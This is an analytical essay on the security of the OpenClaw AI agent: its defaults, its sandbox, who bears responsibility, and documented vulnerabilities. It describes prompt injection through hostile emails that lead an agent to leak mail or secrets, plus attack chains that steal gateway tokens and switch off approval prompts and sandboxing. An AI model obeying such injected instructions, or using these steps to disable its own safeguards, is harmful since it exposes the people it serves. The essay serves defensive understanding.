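Yuan stopped work on new features for 90 days and moved the engineers to safety and privacy. Within days Zoom turned on passwords and waiting rooms by default for free accounts, so a host had to admit each guest. These changes made it harder to get in by guessing a meeting's number. But *A First Look at Zoombombing* (Ling et al., 2021) found that most calls for Zoombombing on Twitter and 4chan came from insiders, often students who wanted strangers to disrupt their own class. A student who posts the link can post the password with it. The new defaults therefore addressed one predictable mistake, leaving meetings open, but did little about insiders, a threat Zoom's designers had missed.

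Yuan could order such a halt because he ran a company with paid engineers. OpenClaw's maintainers kept adding features during their own rush. By OpenClaw's count, it shipped 106 releases in the 230 days before version 2.0, or about one every two days. It then paused releases for nearly seven weeks, mainly because the volume of new work had become too much for the software's foundations and release process.

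### What OpenClaw 2.0 made easier

By default, OpenClaw accepted connections only from the machine it ran on, which was safer than early Redis's default, but many operators changed the setting. Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that users were exposing OpenClaw's administration page to the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by trying to break in, warned that outsiders could use a misconfigured page to read every credential the agent used.

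OpenClaw 2.0 came out in August 2026, seven months after the surge, and made installation much easier. By then the maintainers knew a good deal about their users. Setup now searches the computer for existing access to a model, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, checks that the model responds, and opens a chat. The maintainers announced that they had cut or simplified a lot of the configuration and moved the rest out of initial setup. In February they had defended the terminal installer, arguing that it put security decisions in front of new users at the start.

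The announcement's first example of intended use is an agent that watches a parent's inbox for emails from the children's school and sends a Telegram message when something important arrives. This is almost exactly the case of the mother and the museum trip, and the maintainers were now offering such an agent to parents who want an easy setup. After this, it is hard to argue that the project never intended such use.

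Some of the new installer's choices are good examples of secure defaults. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for 2.0, the installer stops before changing anything if the result would be a gateway that others on the network could reach without logging in. Earlier advice had told operators not to create such an installation. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* adds that automated installations still have to acknowledge the risks. OpenClaw also gave people who install the agent on a machine without a screen a one-time link to the control panel and a template for an encrypted tunnel. These give someone who has just rented a server an easy and safe way to see the panel, when they might otherwise open the gateway to the whole internet.

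The sandbox did not change in the same way and is still off unless the operator turns it on. The security chapter of OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* states that "direct execution remains the default", which TechSpot also noted in its coverage of the release. OpenAI, Steinberger's employer, lists sandboxing among the controls it uses to run persistent agents like OpenClaw internally, along with automatic review of actions and a separate identity for each agent. A company has more to protect than a household and more staff to set up the protection, but OpenClaw's default still leaves beginners without a safeguard that experts use.

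A sandbox would probably have given the mother only partial protection. If a hostile email told her agent to search the computer for saved passwords, a well-configured sandbox would probably have kept those files out of reach. If the email told the agent to forward fifty messages, the sandbox might have made no difference, because she had given the agent access to her mail and forwarding is an ordinary use of it. OpenClaw's documentation also lists exceptions that stay outside the sandbox even when it is on, including the gateway process and any tool the operator has exempted. The "non-main" setting sandboxes only sessions other than the operator's main one. That would help with a group chat full of strangers, but an email the agent read during the mother's own conversation would still be handled outside the sandbox.

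Version 2.0 also introduced a store for passwords and keys. An operator can mark a secret as protected, and the gateway then inserts it into a web request to an approved address without showing it to the model. This addresses a real danger, since a model can't repeat a password it has never seen. However, the protection works only for certain web requests made on the gateway's own machine, and the store does not encrypt its contents on disk, relying instead on the file permissions of OpenClaw's folder.

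File permissions can keep out other accounts on the same computer, but they do little against a command that the agent runs as the operator. An injected instruction could in principle get the agent to read the secrets from the file, even though the new store had hidden them from the model. Encryption alone might not prevent this, because the gateway has to be able to unlock the secrets, and a command with the same access may be able to find the key. Encryption would mainly help if somebody stole the disk or a backup. Confining the agent's commands would do more to protect the secrets from a manipulated agent, so the decision to leave the sandbox off also weakens the new store. Operators can use a separate password manager instead, but they have to set it up themselves.

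Many of the improvements also apply only to what people do after upgrading. Existing sessions without one of the new permission settings keep their old behaviour, and plugins that were already enabled keep the access they had. This avoids breaking working setups, but people who joined in the first rush still have some of their original settings, much like the owners of old MongoDB databases.

Defaults can also become looser. In September, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* let agents on the same gateway read and search one another's conversations, including other users' transcripts, unless the operator had set a limit. The maintainers prominently advised people in the release notes to review their settings before upgrading, but an operator who upgrades without reading that advice still gets the looser setting.

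### When a strict default gets in the way

The maintainers' best reply is again that a safer agent would be less useful. Shea-Blymyer, the Georgetown researcher, told Fortune that this is the "fundamental tension" in such systems. Steinberger wrote in OpenClaw's account of its security work that nothing that can run tools, hold credentials and install plugins "is safe by default".

The maintainers have already accepted some of the drawbacks of stricter settings, including the loss of features for single-machine users. *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, a repost of release notes from the end of March, describes one stricter default. OpenClaw now blocks the installation of a new plugin if a scan finds dangerous code or if the scan fails. Some plugins that used to install normally may therefore need an explicit override with "dangerously" in its name. The extra step delays operators who trust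 the plugin by a minute, but it gives those who don't know what the plugin contains a reason to stop.

Another short-lived attempt, in version 2026.3.2, made a narrow set of messaging tools the default for new installations. By version 2026.3.7, five days later going by the version numbers, new local setups that didn't specify a set of tools got a broader one meant for coding. An agent that can only exchange messages is much safer, but it can't do most of what people have seen in the demonstrations.

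A strict default loses most of its value if too many people undo it. In the invented example, only 5% of users changed the safe setting, which left 50,000 exposed. If the setting blocked something that most people wanted, perhaps 60% would change it, and 600,000 would be exposed. Some of them would probably follow the first advice they found online and switch off more than they needed to, like the Redis users who deleted the address restriction.

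So the objection is a strong argument against removing the agent's tools, but a weak one against the other changes. Almost nobody needs a gateway that strangers can reach without a password, and the maintainers have now blocked that setup without removing anything useful. Steinberger is right that no setting makes the agent safe, but secure defaults don't have to be perfect. Redis's protected mode, for example, left thousands of servers open but still kept strangers out of many others.

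The sandbox falls between these cases. Turning it on for everyone would break tasks that need the operator's own files or programs, and it usually depends on container software such as Docker, which a parent setting up an inbox assistant is unlikely to have. But the 2.0 installer already searches the computer for model subscriptions. It could also look for container software, turn the sandbox on where it finds some, and ask the operator about each folder when a task first needs it. People without container software would be no worse off than they are now, and the installer could at least tell them in one sentence that the agent's commands will run with full access to their account.

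## The case that distributors, employers and model companies are responsible

On the third view of responsibility, distributors, employers and model companies should carry most of the risk because they have money, security staff and a point at which they can step in. Distributors repackage OpenClaw for customers, employers control many of the accounts it reads, and model companies process most of its decisions. Users and maintainers are much less well equipped. A warning in the installer would still leave a parent to judge how risky it is to give a program full access to her account, and stricter defaults would be more work for a small group of maintainers, most of whom have day jobs.

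Most people who hold this view argue for only one part of it. The analyst at Forrester urges employers to act because users "will not self-regulate". Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026), a guide by the company's security researchers, states that responsibility for an agent "shifts to the organization" when the organisation runs it on its own machines. Microsoft has an interest in this argument because it sells the managed alternative, but the point is sound, since only the organisation running the machines can secure them.

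### Companies that repackage the agent

OpenClaw's licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and sell the result. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, counted more than 50 forks, rewrites and imitations within three months of the surge. Several come from large Chinese companies. Tencent's QClaw lets people control a computer through WeChat, and Z.ai's AutoClaw installs on a desktop with one click. MiniMax's hosted version, MaxClaw, takes ten seconds to set up and requires no technical skill. Shadow, the OpenClaw maintainer, had told people who couldn't use a command line not to use OpenClaw, but these companies sought them as customers.

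A distributor can do a lot to protect such customers. It chooses the version of OpenClaw, the default settings and the add-ons. If it also hosts the agent, it can patch every customer's copy on the same day, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers have to wait for each operator to upgrade. It can also filter requests, as the website for KimiClaw, a version from the Chinese company Moonshot, does by refusing to pass on messages that mention certain sensitive system files. That stops some crude misuse, but the filter checks what the user types, so it would miss a hostile instruction that reaches the agent in an email.

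Distributors can also make the agent more dangerous. In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran 205 tests, covering 13 categories of attack, on OpenClaw and five company versions. When they ran OpenClaw and KimiClaw on the same model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread from one machine to others succeeded 8.33% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% of the time on KimiClaw. The sample is probably small, since those percentages would fit 1 success in 12 tests and 8 in 12, and the researchers picked this comparison from many. Even so, a gap that wide is unlikely to be pure chance.

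Since the model was the same, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the software around it. They suggest that KimiClaw carries out longer chains of steps and restrains them less. A company with paid engineers apparently made this kind of attack easier than in the free original, so money and staff don't guarantee a safer product.

### How a copy inherits flaws

The 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, part of the Chinese security company 360, used its own AI agent to search OpenClaw and ten derivatives for vulnerabilities. Its *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (May 2026) lists 23 confirmed flaws, of which only four were in OpenClaw and the rest were in the derivatives.

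| Product | Flaws | Highest severity | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobot | 7 | High | Access control, unwanted network requests, file paths, prompt injection |
| OpenClaw | 4 | High | Information leaks, denial of service, authorisation |
| CoPaw | 2 | Critical | Remote commands |
| LobsterAI | 2 | High | File reading, file paths |
| PicoClaw | 2 | High | Access control |
| AutoClaw | 1 | High | Remote commands |
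| Molili | 1 | High | Remote commands |
| ZeroClaw | 1 | High | Login bypass |
| ClawX | 1 | Medium | Information leak |
| QClaw | 1 | Medium | Faulty logic |
| Winclaw | 1 | Medium | Login bypass |

These counts don't show which products are safer. Flaws are easier to find in public code than in a closed product, but other researchers had already found hundreds in OpenClaw, so fewer easy ones may have been left. 360 had a tool to promote, but it reported the flaws to the vendors and to China's national vulnerability databases, which makes its findings more credible than a total that appeared only in an advertisement.

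A derivative can inherit a flaw most simply by including the flawed code. 360 surveyed five typical derivatives and found that they commonly ran OpenClaw at the core and added features around it. One business product, which 360 did not name, included a version of OpenClaw with a login flaw. Once a program had logged in from a private network address, other requests from that address could use part of the system without logging in. OpenClaw had fixed the flaw, but the distributor had not yet adopted the fix.

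Distributors' delays in passing on security fixes are hard to avoid. They often get no advance warning of a flaw, and must then repackage, test and release the updated software. The more they have customised the code, the longer this may take. Meanwhile, attackers can read OpenClaw's published fixes and work out which flaws the older copies still have.

A distributor's own features can add further flaws. One derivative let the agent control a web browser through a service meant only for programs on the same computer. The service had no login, so a malicious web page could connect to it, steal an access token and take over the user's account. Another derivative had an email skill that saved attachments without checking their file names, so a sender could overwrite important system files. A parent who had installed this product to watch for emails from school would have been exposed to anyone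 who knew her email address.

360 found some of OpenClaw's flaws in products that contained none of its code. Their developers had rewritten the agent but kept its basic design, in which a program with wide access to a computer handles files, links and messages from strangers. In one rewrite, a check meant to stop the agent from connecting to private network addresses missed an alternative way of writing them, the same kind of mistake OpenClaw's developers had made.

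Another rewrite required a six-digit code from each new device and locked out anyone who guessed too often. However, it identified guessers only by a label they could change, so an attacker could pose as a series of new visitors and work through the million possible codes. 360 notes that the danger is mainly to servers on the public internet. On a private network, hardly anyone could have tried. The developers had replaced OpenClaw's code, but their protection was safe only in the kind of setting OpenClaw was first written for.

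### When staff bring the agent to work

An employer often has OpenClaw on its network without having chosen it. James Wilson, a technology editor interviewed by Krebs on Security, thought many people were "just spinning this up on their laptop" without isolating it. Sometimes the employee hasn't chosen it either. An attacker tampered with a release of Cline, an AI coding assistant, so that it installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. It makes little sense to hold an operator responsible for an agent she doesn't know she has, but a company's security team might find it.

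In February, Microsoft researchers advised against running OpenClaw on any standard personal or work computer. They said an organisation that wanted to try it should use a separate machine or virtual machine, create accounts solely for the agent and give it no sensitive data. They also advised watching the agent's saved instructions for unexpected changes and being ready to wipe the machine and start again. Forrester recommended similar isolation and said a person should approve risky actions, such as deleting data or sending email outside the company.

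This is good advice for a trial, though an agent that sees no sensitive data can't manage most people's inboxes. A company can decide not to use an agent for email or pay somebody to design a safer version, but the mother in the earlier example has no staff to design one for her.

Employers also have ways to find undeclared agents. Microsoft published searches for "openclaw", "moltbot" and "clawdbot" among the programs on a company's computers, and for skills installed from ClawHub. These would find most ordinary installations but could easily miss a rewrite with a different name. If the agent runs on an employee's own laptop, the company may not be able to inspect the machine, but it may still notice that a new app has broad access to a work account. Forrester's analyst suggested, half in jest, that a wave of requests for Mac minis was another sign.

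Sales figures would not include this sort of adoption. Li and colleagues contrast OpenClaw's 360,000 stars with its "zero Fortune 500 customers" as of April, and argue that big companies need access controls and audit trails that it lacks. But many people in a company can use a free program without the company being a customer. Microsoft is in the Fortune 500, and according to GeekWire (2026), more than 3,000 of its employees a day were testing ClawPilot, a desktop program based on OpenClaw, as of 1 May, up from 100 a week earlier.

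Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had likened OpenClaw to a virus a few months before. Microsoft's researchers still advised keeping it off ordinary workstations while their colleagues were building a product on it. These positions can be consistent if the product adds the protections OpenClaw lacks, and Microsoft tried to add them. Mitchell (2026), in *Microsoft launches Scout personal agent for 365 work*, reported in June that the product, Scout, acts under its own identity and within the permissions that users and their organisations set.

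Microsoft says it checks and signs every software package in Scout. It treats the container the agent runs in as untrusted, and keeps the agent's access tokens and permission rules outside it. An attacker who took control of the agent through a hostile email would therefore not automatically get the tokens, but might still misuse the agent's legitimate access. An administrator has to set a policy before staff can install Scout, and somebody has to opt in explicitly. These are much the same precautions that Microsoft's researchers urged in February, but customers no longer have to set them up themselves from a guide.

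Even so, Microsoft seems to have let people use the product before some of its controls were ready. When GeekWire described the 3,000 testers, the team was still designing separate identities for its prototype agents, and its leader, Omar Shahine, acknowledged that security hardening had to come first. The company also has a commercial reason to want people to rely on the product. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft wants to make people addicted to Scout, its new AI assistant*, an internal strategy document proposed to "make people addicted" before adding more functions. A distributor with that aim may be reluctant to add a prompt that makes users stop and think.

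### China's restrictions

In March 2026 the Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, including on office computers. They were worried it might delete or leak data, and objected to the energy it used. The restrictions came at the height of what the Chinese media called the "lobster craze", after the project's mascot. Li and colleagues cite one tally in which OpenClaw-related traffic from China rose about fifteenfold that month.

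Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres were announcing measures to build an industry around the same software. These seemingly contradictory policies make sense given what each body stood to lose. A leak from a state bank would harm customers who had never agreed to the experiment. A city that attracted new companies would get the jobs and tax revenue, while users elsewhere would bear most of the losses from an insecure agent.

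The national restrictions resemble a very large employer's policy. They can protect an institution's computers and records, but not an employee's laptop at home. Singapore took a gentler approach. Its digital agency, IMDA, published advice based on the experience of organisations such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent, and told users to be prepared to add safeguards themselves. Such advice passes on what well-staffed organisations have learned, but users still have to apply it on their own.

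### The companies behind the models

Someone who installs the original OpenClaw at home has neither a distributor nor an employer to protect her. Unless she runs her own model, a model company is still involved in every step. The company can look for signs of an attack, close an account or train its model to refuse dangerous requests.

The choice of model affects what an attacker can achieve. In tests by Wang and colleagues, no attempt to send data out succeeded when OpenClaw used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, while 20% succeeded with Kimi K2.5. But attempts to gather information about the computer and its network succeeded 71.4% of the time with GPT-5.4 Mini. Honest administrators also list accounts and services, so a model that refused every such request would be useless for maintenance. The model company sees the request but often can't tell why somebody is making it.

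OpenAI has more influence over OpenClaw than its rivals do. It employs Steinberger, who runs a team there called Claw Labs, and gives the project model access and help with security. In OpenClaw's account of its security work, Steinberger explains that operators can connect OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and use its system for checking individual actions. This goes further than relying on the model to refuse, because a separate check can stop an action the model tries to take. But the operator has to set this up, and Steinberger describes it only for OpenAI's own models. OpenAI's commitments to help keep OpenClaw independent protect people who prefer other companies' models, but they also make it harder to hold OpenAI answerable for OpenClaw's defaults.

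Anthropic made the most forceful use of a model company's control, though it cited capacity, not security. On 4 April 2026 it stopped subscribers from running OpenClaw on their flat-rate Claude plans and said it would extend the restriction to all similar tools. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who said subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools". Agents can run all day, and some people on a $20 plan had used far more computing power than an ordinary chatbot user would. In an email quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), the company mentioned the "outsized strain on our systems".

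People could still use Claude through OpenClaw if they paid for what they used, so the change did not limit what an agent could do on its owner's computer. An operator with an open gateway or no sandbox could pay the higher bill and keep running the same setup.

In mid-May Anthropic announced that subscribers could use outside agents again, but with a separate monthly credit. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) called this condition "a big catch". The credit system was due to start on 15 June, but Anthropic paused it that day and stated that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits, according to its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). In October it added credits for separately billed use to some plans, without changing how subscription use worked. Anthropic had taken a little over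 two months to withdraw one way of using OpenClaw, promise another and shelve the replacement. A model company can clearly act fast, but nobody has yet shown that it can use this power to make outside agents safer.

### What gets past the gatekeepers

No company controls every way of running the agent. Anyone can download OpenClaw's code and pair it with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are also available to download. If the model runs on a home computer, no company receives the requests, so none can inspect or refuse them. Even people who stay with online services have many models to choose from, since Li and colleagues report that OpenClaw users had tried more than 350 by April.

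This objection is strongest for people who are determined to avoid controls, and most beginners aren't. If the easiest version to install comes with a sandbox and a well-defended model, they will probably keep both, even if an expert could assemble something less restricted. A control point can therefore protect many more people than it misses, even if it misses thousands.

But a restriction that makes the easy route expensive can drive ordinary users away from it. Axios reported that some Claude subscribers looked into running models locally after the April change. A small model on a home computer is probably easier to trick than the best commercial ones, which is why Steinberger had advised using strong models. So a company that cut off outside agents for security reasons could leave some of those agents' users less secure.

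Strict gatekeeping is also hard on independent developers. The Next Web (2026) reported that the April change raised some users' costs by up to 50 times. OpenCode, an independent coding tool, had already removed its built-in Claude login in March after Anthropic's servers began rejecting connections made through it. In May, Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, published an explanation of the new billing for its confused customers, but Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to start. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* page bars outside developers from offering a Claude.ai login in their products without the company's permission, so they depend on a supplier that may change its rules after they have built their products around those rules.

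The supplier may also be a competitor. Anthropic sells its own coding agent, and Cherny told users that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and its paid developer service. That is a normal business decision when computing power is scarce. But if the company had cited security, outsiders would have struggled to tell a real precaution from an attempt to weaken a rival. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described how OpenAI used the dispute to attract Claude's heavy users, so a company that acts alone may lose customers to a less cautious one. A published security standard that applied equally to a company's own agents would be fairer and easier for competitors to adopt together.

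A hosted service can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, but one mistake in a shared login system could also expose them all at once. An attacker has to find and enter ten thousand badly configured laptops separately, but may need to break into only one system to reach ten thousand customers of a hosted service.

The case for responsibility is therefore strongest against distributors, because they choose to put the agent in front of beginners, often for money, and can change its settings before anyone installs it. EU law also puts heavier duties on a manufacturer than on an organisation that only supports open-source software. Employers have nearly as strong a duty for the accounts and machines they control, since they can protect customers and colleagues who never agreed to the risk. Model companies should make their models hard to manipulate, but they have less control over the rest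 of an installation. If the mother's agent tries to forward fifty messages, the model company may see the request and the email that prompted it, but it can't be sure whether she wanted them sent. It also can't close a gateway she has left open to the internet.

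## Was the private network ever private?

Many operators left their gateways open to the internet. Others kept them on loopback, as the maintainers advised, but attackers could have reached some of those operators too. Users bear much of the responsibility if the network around the gateway was private until they opened it. But if strangers could always reach a gateway on loopback, the assumption that the network was private was wrong from the start, and careful users were exposed too.

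A loopback connection guarantees only that the program at the other end runs on the same computer, but OpenClaw's early design treated any such program as acting for the operator. In January and February 2026, researchers found three ways the program could be acting for someone else.

### A proxy that made strangers look local

Suppose an operator rents a server and wants to open the agent's control panel from home. A common solution is a *reverse proxy*, a program such as nginx or Caddy that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program on the same server. Websites routinely use them, for instance to encrypt traffic. The gateway can still listen only on loopback, so the setup appears to follow the maintainers' advice.

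When a stranger's request arrives, the proxy opens a new connection to the gateway. Both run on the same server, so this connection comes from 127.0.0.1, the loopback address. The proxy usually records the stranger's real address in a header, a line at the top of the request. Anyone can forge a header, so OpenClaw's `trustedProxies` setting lists the proxies whose headers the gateway should accept. If the operator left that list empty, the gateway treated every visitor from the internet as local. It could then let them in without a login and approve their devices automatically.

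The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly drew attention to the problem and wrote the fix. His patch, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy (#1795)* (O'Reilly, 2026), is dated 26 January 2026 in his local time. With it, the gateway no longer treats a request carrying a proxy's headers as local unless the operator has listed the proxy. The gateway also logs a warning that explains the setting. A day later, *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported on hundreds of control panels that outsiders could reach.

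In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, the Bitsight researcher João Cruz traced how people ended up with such setups. An operator would tell the installer to accept connections from other machines, try to open the panel from elsewhere, and get an error because the connection was not encrypted. The error message recommended Tailscale, a private network service, or opening the panel on the server itself, but the operator wanted to reach it from anywhere. The message also named a setting that turned off the check on which device was connecting. Cruz found that this setting and a reverse proxy were the two most common ways around the error. Operators trying to get past the error may not have realised that it was protecting them.

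This flaw could therefore be exploited only after a deployment mistake, and the maintainers can fairly say they meant the control panel for local use. But even an experienced administrator could easily make that mistake, because running a proxy on the same machine is normal practice for other software. Someone who forgets to list a proxy might expect wrong addresses in the logs, but would hardly expect the gateway to stop requiring a login. The operator had opened the private network to outside traffic, but the gateway's code allowed full access because of a small omission.

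The same reasoning turned up elsewhere in the program. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-29613*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an optional plugin called BlueBubbles accepted any request from a loopback address until version 2026.2.12, so a stranger behind a proxy could get past its password. In OSV's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026), the operator had listed a proxy, but an outsider could forge the headers to look local. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.22. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832*, operators with a proxy on the same machine had to list 127.0.0.1 as trusted, which let any other program on that machine pose as the proxy until a fix in version 2026.5.18.

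OpenClaw's rule is now stricter than O'Reilly's original patch. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that the gateway refuses requests that need its token or password if they come through an unlisted proxy on the same machine. An operator who forgets to list the proxy gets an error message instead of giving strangers access.

### A link that gave away the token

The flaw CVE-2026-25253 could be exploited even if the operator had put nothing on the internet. It was in the control panel, a web page the operator uses to talk to the gateway. The browser stores a *token*, a string of characters that the gateway accepts as proof of login, and the page sends it whenever it connects.

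The page could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it, and it would immediately connect to whatever address the link contained and send the token. An attacker could therefore put his own server's address in a link, and an operator who clicked it would send him her token. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and notes that the attack worked even if the gateway listened only on loopback, where other machines could not connect to it, because the victim's browser made the outbound connection.

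The attacker then had a valid token for a gateway he still couldn't reach. depthfirst, a company that searches code for vulnerabilities, found a way to connect and described it in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). Browsers normally restrict what a page from one website can do with another site, but they don't apply the same restriction to WebSockets, connections that stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. The program that receives a WebSocket connection has to check which site it came from, and OpenClaw's gateway didn't. A page on the attacker's site could therefore use the victim's browser to connect to her local gateway and present the stolen token.

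The token also carried administrator rights, which let its holder change the gateway's settings. depthfirst showed that an attacker could use these rights to switch off approval prompts and run the agent's commands directly on the computer instead of in the sandbox. An attacker with the token could therefore have disabled both protections even if the operator had read the security guide and turned them on.

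The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, released on 29 January judging by the version number. The flaw became public on 1 February, when depthfirst published its account and NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) appeared. The control panel now requires confirmation before it connects to a new gateway address. A second researcher had independently reported the same bug, so an attacker could probably have found it too.

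The attack worked only if the victim visited a malicious page in a browser that held a token from an earlier use of the control panel. depthfirst built a working demonstration but did not report any victims. Still, the mother in the earlier example would have met both conditions, without changing any settings, if she had used the control panel on her laptop and then followed a bad link in an email.

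### A website that guessed the password

On 26 February Oasis Security published an attack, also called ClawJacked, that didn't need a stolen token. *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a malicious website could attack a password-protected local gateway when its operator visited the site. The attack again used the browser to open a WebSocket connection to the gateway, then exploited three privileges that the gateway gave to local connections.

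The gateway limited password guesses but exempted connections from the same computer, and it did not log their failed attempts. Oasis managed hundreds of guesses a second from an ordinary web page. At that speed, trying a list of common passwords takes less than a second, and a large dictionary takes minutes. Once the page had found the password, it registered itself as a new device, which the gateway approved automatically because the connection was local. The attacker then had full control of the agent, and nothing appeared on the operator's screen.

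Each exemption makes sense if the only local programs are the operator's. Limiting guesses could lock her out of her own gateway, and asking her to approve an app on the same laptop would be a nuisance. Oasis thought the designers had probably not considered a website's code connecting from inside the browser. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), an independent check of OpenClaw's code from early February, shows how easy the oversight was to make. It dismissed a complaint about localhost administration without a login as a "design choice", because "the threat model trusts the local machine".

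Guessing worked only on passwords that a person had made up. A random token of 24 hexadecimal digits has 16²⁴ possible values, or about 8 × 10²⁸, and trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take more than two billion billion years. Oasis had therefore shown that operators who relied on a memorable password, an option OpenClaw offered, had very little protection, but not that a website could take over every installation.

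The maintainers rated the flaw high severity and fixed it within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The January fix had closed off one way to get the token, but websites could evidently still connect to the local gateway, since Oasis did so from an unrelated site.

OpenClaw now treats browsers differently from other local programs. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway*, the gateway always limits guesses from web pages. The sample configuration allows ten failures a minute and then imposes a five-minute lockout, so a page could make fewer than 3,000 guesses a day, compared with about 26 million at 300 guesses a second.

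The gateway still automatically approves devices that connect directly from the same computer, though an operator can turn this off. After wrong guesses, it delays local programs other than browsers but never locks them out. OpenClaw's maintainers concede that the delay would not stop an attacker who can open many local connections at once. They thus still assume that local programs are trustworthy, but have made an exception for web pages.

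### A false assumption that had been harmless

Most programs on Steinberger's Mac could already read his files. Web page scripts also run on the Mac, but the browser keeps them away from his files because strangers write them and he visits the pages without checking their code. The gateway accepted connections from these scripts, which gave them a way around the browser's protection.

So even for a single developer at home, the network was not private in the way the program needed, at least once the gateway accepted these connections while he had a browser open. He was safe mainly because nobody would write an attack on a program with one user. The assumption that the network was private was already false before the rush of new users gave attackers a reason to exploit the error. The reverse proxy is closer to the usual idea of drift, since an assumption that was reasonable for a Mac in Vienna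 failed when people moved the program to rented servers.

Both browser attacks worked against one person using one laptop, which weakens the case for leaving security to the operator, including Steinberger's point about multi-user threats. A user could have protected herself from password guessing by choosing a random token, if she had known that websites could make guesses. She could do little about the leaking link except install the update or avoid the control panel. The project was responsible for both flaws, and only it could fix them for everyone.

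The maintainers fixed both flaws quickly, but the fixes protected only users who installed them. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* reports that in early February, about ten days after the final renaming, 78% of the exposed control panels in one scan still carried the name Clawdbot or Moltbot. Those versions probably lacked the January fixes. Cruz saw the number of Moltbot installations rise after the project had become OpenClaw, and could not explain why people were still installing the old version.

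Besides web pages, the gateway also trusted local programs too much. The security company Cyera reported that a program the agent had started could claim to be acting for the owner, and OpenClaw would accept the claim. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the program needed a valid token, but OpenClaw did not check whether that token carried the owner's rights. An attacker who used malicious text to get the agent to run code could therefore gain control of the gateway's security settings. The maintainers received the report on 22 April and published fixes the next day.

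### Where the gateway listened by default

Researchers disagree about how private the default installation was. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* describes a gateway that listened on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network address the computer has, without a login. HEAL Security also gives 0.0.0.0 as the default and blames it for exposing installations. But *OpenClaw in the Wild*, from the internet-scanning company Censys, says the program listens locally unless somebody changes it. If Akamai and HEAL Security are right, many operators exposed themselves just by keeping the default, whereas on Censys' account they had to change it first.

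The project's documents and code largely settle the matter, because the default depends on how people installed OpenClaw.

| Version | Installation | Default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026.2.6-3 | Ordinary | Loopback | *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* |
| 2026.2.6-3 | Docker Compose | All addresses | *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* |
| Current | Ordinary | Loopback | OpenClaw |
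| Current | Container | All addresses, except with Tailscale's sharing features | OpenClaw |

A Docker container has its own network, so a browser on the same laptop could not connect to a gateway that listened only on the container's loopback address. OpenClaw's *Docker*, from version 2026.5.7, gives this as the reason the setup script uses "lan" mode. In this mode, the gateway listens on all the container's addresses, and Docker forwards a port (a numbered connection point) from the computer to the container.

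On a laptop behind a home router, this usually exposes the gateway to the home network at most, but on a rented server the forwarded port may be open to the whole internet. The name "lan", for local area network, could mislead an operator into thinking that only nearby machines can connect. OpenClaw's maintainers warn that traffic to a forwarded Docker port takes a different route through the system's firewall rules, so an ordinary rule that blocks the port may have no effect. They supply rules for this case, but an operator has to know that she needs them.

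The listening address also matters less if the gateway requires a login. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that it did not require one by default until late January. The maintainers tightened the rule on 26 January, and by early February the gateway would not start on any address other than loopback without a token or password. However, Cruz found that it accepted the single letter "a" as a password. OpenClaw's security audit now warns about anything shorter than 24 characters.

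Claims that OpenClaw was open to the internet "out of the box" are therefore wrong for the ordinary installation and partly right for Docker, where exposure depended on the surrounding network. This makes the maintainers' record better than some of the security companies suggested, but the container default was most dangerous for the people most likely to run Docker on a rented server.

### What the scans counted

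An *exposed instance* is an installation whose gateway is reachable from the public internet. Several companies tried to count them, and their totals range from about a thousand to more than 600,000. Cruz discovered that one publicized world map of exposed gateways actually showed terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.

Scanners find gateways by sending requests to internet addresses and looking for something distinctive in the replies. Censys searched for pages with the title "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control", so its January count missed any panel already named OpenClaw. Cruz's team at Bitsight sent a special request to the gateway's usual port on every public address once a day. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, recognised the panel by its icon and by certificates and domain names. Its report *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*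 describes a dashboard that updated every 15 minutes, which explains why news reports of the same research gave different totals. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* used an early figure, while The Register's *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* used a later one.

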